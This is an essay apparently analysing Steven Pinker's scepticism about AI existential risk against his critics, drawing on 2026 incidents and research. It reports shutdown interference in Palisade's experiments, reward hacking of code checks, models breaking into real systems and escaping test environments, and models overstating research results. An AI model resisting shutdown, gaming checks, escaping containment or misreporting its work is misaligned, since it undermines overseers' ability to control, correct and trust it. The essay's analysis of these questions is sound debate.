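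Training can lead to this without anybody giving a bad instruction. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of checks. An honest solution passes 70% of the time, and a trick that fools the checks passes 95% of the time. Training will then favour the trick, even if the developer and the model could both explain why it is unwanted. If the developer withholds the reward whenever they catch the trick, honest solutions earn more on average once the developer catches it more than about 26% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.74 is roughly 0.70. What the model learns therefore depends on how often the developer detects the trick, however well the model understands the task.

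In the Popular Science extract, Pinker himself gives the example of an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The story is far-fetched, but the AI in it goes wrong because its designers chose training examples that didn't separate happiness from smiling, which usually accompanies it, not because they wrote down a foolish definition of happiness.

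Newer stories of catastrophe often involve no misunderstanding. In the "AI 2027" ending that Pinker quotes in his November 2026 essay, the AI behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved". It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and later kills people because they are in its way. There are many reasons to doubt this story, but the AI in it understands what curing a disease means, so Pinker's charge of self-contradiction does not apply.

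### Evidence from current models

A system can hack its reward without understanding what people want. Russell told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media "don't know that human beings exist at all", yet they learn to manipulate their users. Language models are a better test of whether a system can understand a goal and not pursue it, because they can follow an instruction in plain English.

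In Palisade's shutdown experiments, some models interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to. If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right that this came from confusion about priorities, the models misread the request, which is a modest failure. Clearer wording stopped the interference in the version the two researchers studied, and Pinker could fairly say that a person with two conflicting instructions might get them wrong too. But clearer wording did not always work in Palisade's own experiments, so some models may have understood the instruction and not cared about it, which would be more worrying.

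Either way, a model that keeps working on maths problems instead of allowing a shutdown is far from causing a catastrophe such as using people as raw material. In 2026, models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, which came closer to real harm but did not threaten humanity either. Such failures would become an existential risk only if systems had far more power over the world and people lost the ability to notice and correct them.

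Russell himself told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or strongly restrict further development. A model that understands an instruction but disregards it would be such a warning, if people can distinguish it from one that misunderstood the instruction.

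## Will ordinary engineering make AI safe?

Russell's hope that people will get early warnings and act on them resembles Pinker's view of engineering in general. In the Fridman episode, Pinker said that engineers do not "implement a system with massive control before testing it". His confidence depends on three premises:

1. Engineers test a system before they give it control over anything important.
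2. When a system fails anyway, they find the fault and correct it, as they have with cars and aircraft.
3. AI improves gradually, so there is time to do both.

Tests don't have to catch every fault if engineers can fix the rest later. But later fixes work only if the system hasn't become far more powerful in the meantime, so the argument depends on how fast AI improves.

Pinker's argument that ordinary engineering will make AI safe has conditions. He told Fridman that he would worry if the culture of engineering changed radically. He also said that some engineers might be irresponsible, in which case the law would have to stop them from doing things that are "stupid by their own standards". In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker suggested that each danger of AI would need its own mix of "policies and patches", just as falls, fires and drownings do. His argument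 is therefore a prediction about how engineers and governments will behave, and the conduct of AI companies can be evidence for or against it.

### Cars, aircraft and bombs

Pinker's main evidence is the history of accidents. In *Enlightenment Now* he plotted death rates from plane crashes, car crashes, workplace accidents and lightning, all of which fell steeply. He credited engineers who worry about whether their inventions will hurt someone. In a 2023 passage reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complained that discussions of AI catastrophe were "unmoored" from subjects including the history of technology.

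The graphs are good evidence that machines can become both more powerful and safer. But engineers did not achieve this alone, since legislators made people wear seat belts and courts made manufacturers pay for defects. Pinker can accept this because he allows for regulation, but it means that a safety-minded profession may not be enough. Engineers also learned much of what they know about aircraft safety by studying crashes, so death rates fell partly because people learned from earlier deaths.

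Fridman raised nuclear weapons as a less comforting comparison. Pinker called building them "a massive mistake" but rejected the analogy because nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are designed to destroy things. He also listed weapons that people imagined but never deployed, such as systems for setting off earthquakes and tsunamis in enemy countries.

Aaronson had already answered this argument in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that any case that relies on programmers choosing not to build something destructive has to deal with the fact that people built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. Dangerous AI would also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy code, and "it would only take one".

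Pinker's account of the bomb supports Aaronson's argument. He told Fridman that the Allies began the project because they feared the Nazis might get there first, and that it was then hard to stop. Responsible people in a race built something that Pinker thinks they should not have built. The difference in purpose makes AI much less dangerous than a bomb when AI works as intended, but it does not remove the pressure of a race, which can lead people to skip the tests that Pinker relies on.

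### Waymo's record

Self-driving cars are a useful test of Pinker's argument because an AI system controls a machine that can kill. On the podcast, he said they could bring the 40,000 annual deaths on American roads close to zero. By July 2022 he was less sure about the timing. He wrote to Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that AI drivers better than humans appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as those from Alphabet's Waymo, already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers.

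By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) cites the company's estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. This implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer, which implies that about three occurred. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

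Waymo makes these comparisons itself, and it stated in an earlier edition of the data that its human benchmarks were for surface streets. The figures therefore provide little reassurance about freeways, where the cars have had more trouble. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated incidents in which cars drove into active construction zones, and a widely shared clip of one trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt that year. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix at the end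 of November (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

This mostly supports Pinker's case. The cars seem far safer than human drivers on city streets, and when they drove badly on freeways, the regulator and the company took them off before anyone died. Testing had missed the problem, but correcting it afterward worked because a car in a construction zone endangers only a few people and Waymo can keep its whole fleet off the freeways whenever it chooses.

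### Failures that nobody can correct

The main objection to Pinker is that people can correct a system after it fails only if they survive the first serious failure and are still in control afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of a technology has a 5% chance of a serious failure that the tests miss. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If people can recover from 99 out of 100 of these failures, the chance of one they can't recover from is only about 0.5%. If they can't recover from any, that chance is about 40%, even though the engineers were just as careful.

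Pinker's examples come from technologies whose failures are nearly always recoverable. A plane crash may kill everyone on board, but investigators can still examine the wreckage and the manufacturer can change the design. His critics think the share of recoverable failures will fall as AI systems become more capable and people hand them more control. The accident graphs cannot show whether the critics are right, because none of the machines they cover could have ended civilisation or interfered with its own repair.

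The argument also requires competition to leave companies enough time for testing. If a company spends an extra six months on tests, a less careful rival may release its model first. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander notes that AI companies have begun to suggest coordinating to slow progress. A company that felt free to test for as long as it liked would have less reason to ask its rivals to slow down too, although Pinker could take the suggestion as evidence that the safety culture he described remains strong.

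### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases involving the company's Claude models. Anthropic was testing how well the models could attack computer systems and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

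OpenAI, Meta and Google have had incidents similar to Anthropic's. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, recounts how OpenAI agents worked together to escape a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. CNN (August 2026) reported on a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported on Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

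Pinker's side can point out that these were tests, which is when engineers hope to discover such behaviour. The damage was limited, and the companies could investigate what had happened. OpenAI's agents left a detailed record in the tens of thousands of messages they exchanged about what they were doing. Engineers also know how to prevent the kind of configuration mistake behind the Anthropic cases.

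Critics object that the tests themselves caused the harm. Pinker assumes that engineers can examine a system safely before they give it any power, but a test is only safe if it keeps the system contained. He told Fridman that he saw no signs that engineers would "suddenly do idiotic things". But a mistake in the setup, not idiocy, let Anthropic's models reach the internet, and the models carried on when they had reason to stop.

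The cases fit Pinker's account of engineering better than they fit a story of sudden doom, because people found the failures and survived them. But they weaken his premise about testing, and similar failures would be much more worrying in a more capable future model that left no readable record.

### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker's remaining premise is that AI improves gradually. On the podcast he called the idea of a sudden jump through recursive self-improvement "magical thinking". According to Aaronson's review, Pinker also argued in *Enlightenment Now* that an AI with a brilliant plan for improving itself would still need a chip factory, raw materials and human cooperation. Aaronson imagined a mammoth using the same reasoning to reassure itself about early humans. The mammoth would have been right in the short term, because intelligence does not magically produce spears, but humans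 did eventually make them.

Pinker's doubts follow from his definition of intelligence, which he gave in the June 2022 debate as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this view, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments, and no single quantity that an AI could keep accumulating. He expected "just better and better gadgets". In July he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and would recognise, but which correspond to no real mechanism.

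Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if people would recognise the thing when they saw it, and that whether anyone can build it is a separate question. He gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later.

Pinker doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a search a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson rightly objected that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson's AI is a copy of Einstein, so it already has Einstein's talent for skipping most of the bad theories.

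Pinker gave a better reply when he argued that science has to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials. If half the time on a project goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, the same speedup makes the project almost ten times faster. Self-improvement would therefore be slow in a field like medicine and could be very fast in mathematics, which needs few experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments are mostly training runs, which take time and a lot of computing power.

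### Alexander's charge

In his October 2026 letter, Alexander accused Pinker of repeatedly underrating AI progress. He cited remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and wrote that with each new GPT model, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent.

The 2022 case is the clearest. Gary Marcus had shown that OpenAI's GPT-3 could fail at questions like how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to avoid such mistakes. When asked whether they would, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and by the time of the letter an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023, when chatbots still made mistakes about whether someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon,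 Pinker again doubted that they would improve exponentially.

Alexander is right that these doubts have aged badly, but he overstates how firmly Pinker held them. Pinker hedged his 2022 answer, admitted that large neural networks had already refuted his intuitions about them, and predicted that technology would keep surprising people. His view of intelligence as a mechanism doesn't imply that progress will stop at any particular point. That also weakens his case, because it gives him no reason to expect AI to stop short of the best humans.

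The view has also been a poor guide to how AI would improve. In 2022 Pinker asked who would care whether the best AI driver was also a good babysitter. Waymo's cars are specialised in this way, but language models are not. Alexander notes that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills. This makes testing harder, because engineers who check a model for its intended job may overlook something else it has learned to do.

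### Has AI begun to speed itself up?

Alexander's examples show that AI kept getting better, not that it jumped suddenly, but the difference may matter less than it seems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it rises from 5 to 15, but the same smooth growth later takes it from 66 to 200, from well below the average person to beyond almost everyone. The board game Go is a real example. According to Bensinger and colleagues, AI took about a year to get from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

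The 2026 evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt (October 2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually strong result to more computing power and investment. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely for any help AI gives its developers.

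Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested the kind of work that a sudden jump would require. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

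The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reached a much more dramatic conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

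Epoch's result deserves more weight than a forecast as evidence of what models can do now, and it supports Pinker's case. DeepMind's work has also sped up less than the amount of code AI writes there might suggest, as his point about waiting for experiments would predict. But Pinker called self-improvement magical thinking, and people at leading labs now measure it and disagree about how large it is. None of this evidence shows that a jump is coming, or that engineers can count on having decades to test and correct their systems.

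### The worry budget

Pinker's other reason for not dwelling on AI catastrophe was that people can worry about only so much, and that too much dread leads to fatalism. He told Fridman that people should match their worry to the probability of harm, and complained that the United States spends vast sums fighting terrorism, which kills very few Americans in most years, while presidential debates ignore nuclear war. He still held this view of AI in 2026, when he published his letter to Alexander under the subheading "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

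In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker supported the point about fatalism with a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey shows that the two attitudes go together, but not that warnings cause people to give up.

Phil Torres replied that fear can also motivate people to act, and said that learning how much humanity could lose led Torres to study existential risk. Torres also objected that scholars in the field have thought about the psychological effects of their warnings, and that the point of studying disasters is to prevent them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that if the dangers of AI are easy to avoid, people lose little by working on them early, but if they are hard to avoid, people lose a great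 deal by starting late.

MIRI's argument is persuasive as a case for a modest research programme, which takes up very little of the public's attention, but weaker as a case for frightening everyone. Pinker's worry budget argument is mainly a reason to be careful about how people talk about AI risk. It has no bearing on how large the risk is, and he conceded in the book that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

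### The statement on Anthropic

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, Pinker was the first listed signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

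Pinker had told Fridman that irresponsible engineers might make regulation necessary, and he has now endorsed a charge of recklessness against a leading AI developer. The text attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, though, and gives no view on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. Its signatories, who include MIRI president Nate Soares and Pinker's old critic Torres (now Émile P. Torres), disagree about that. In his long reply to Alexander, published later that month, Pinker was still sceptical of the "AI 2027" scenario. On 27 November he made the case again in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview with Shermer (2026).
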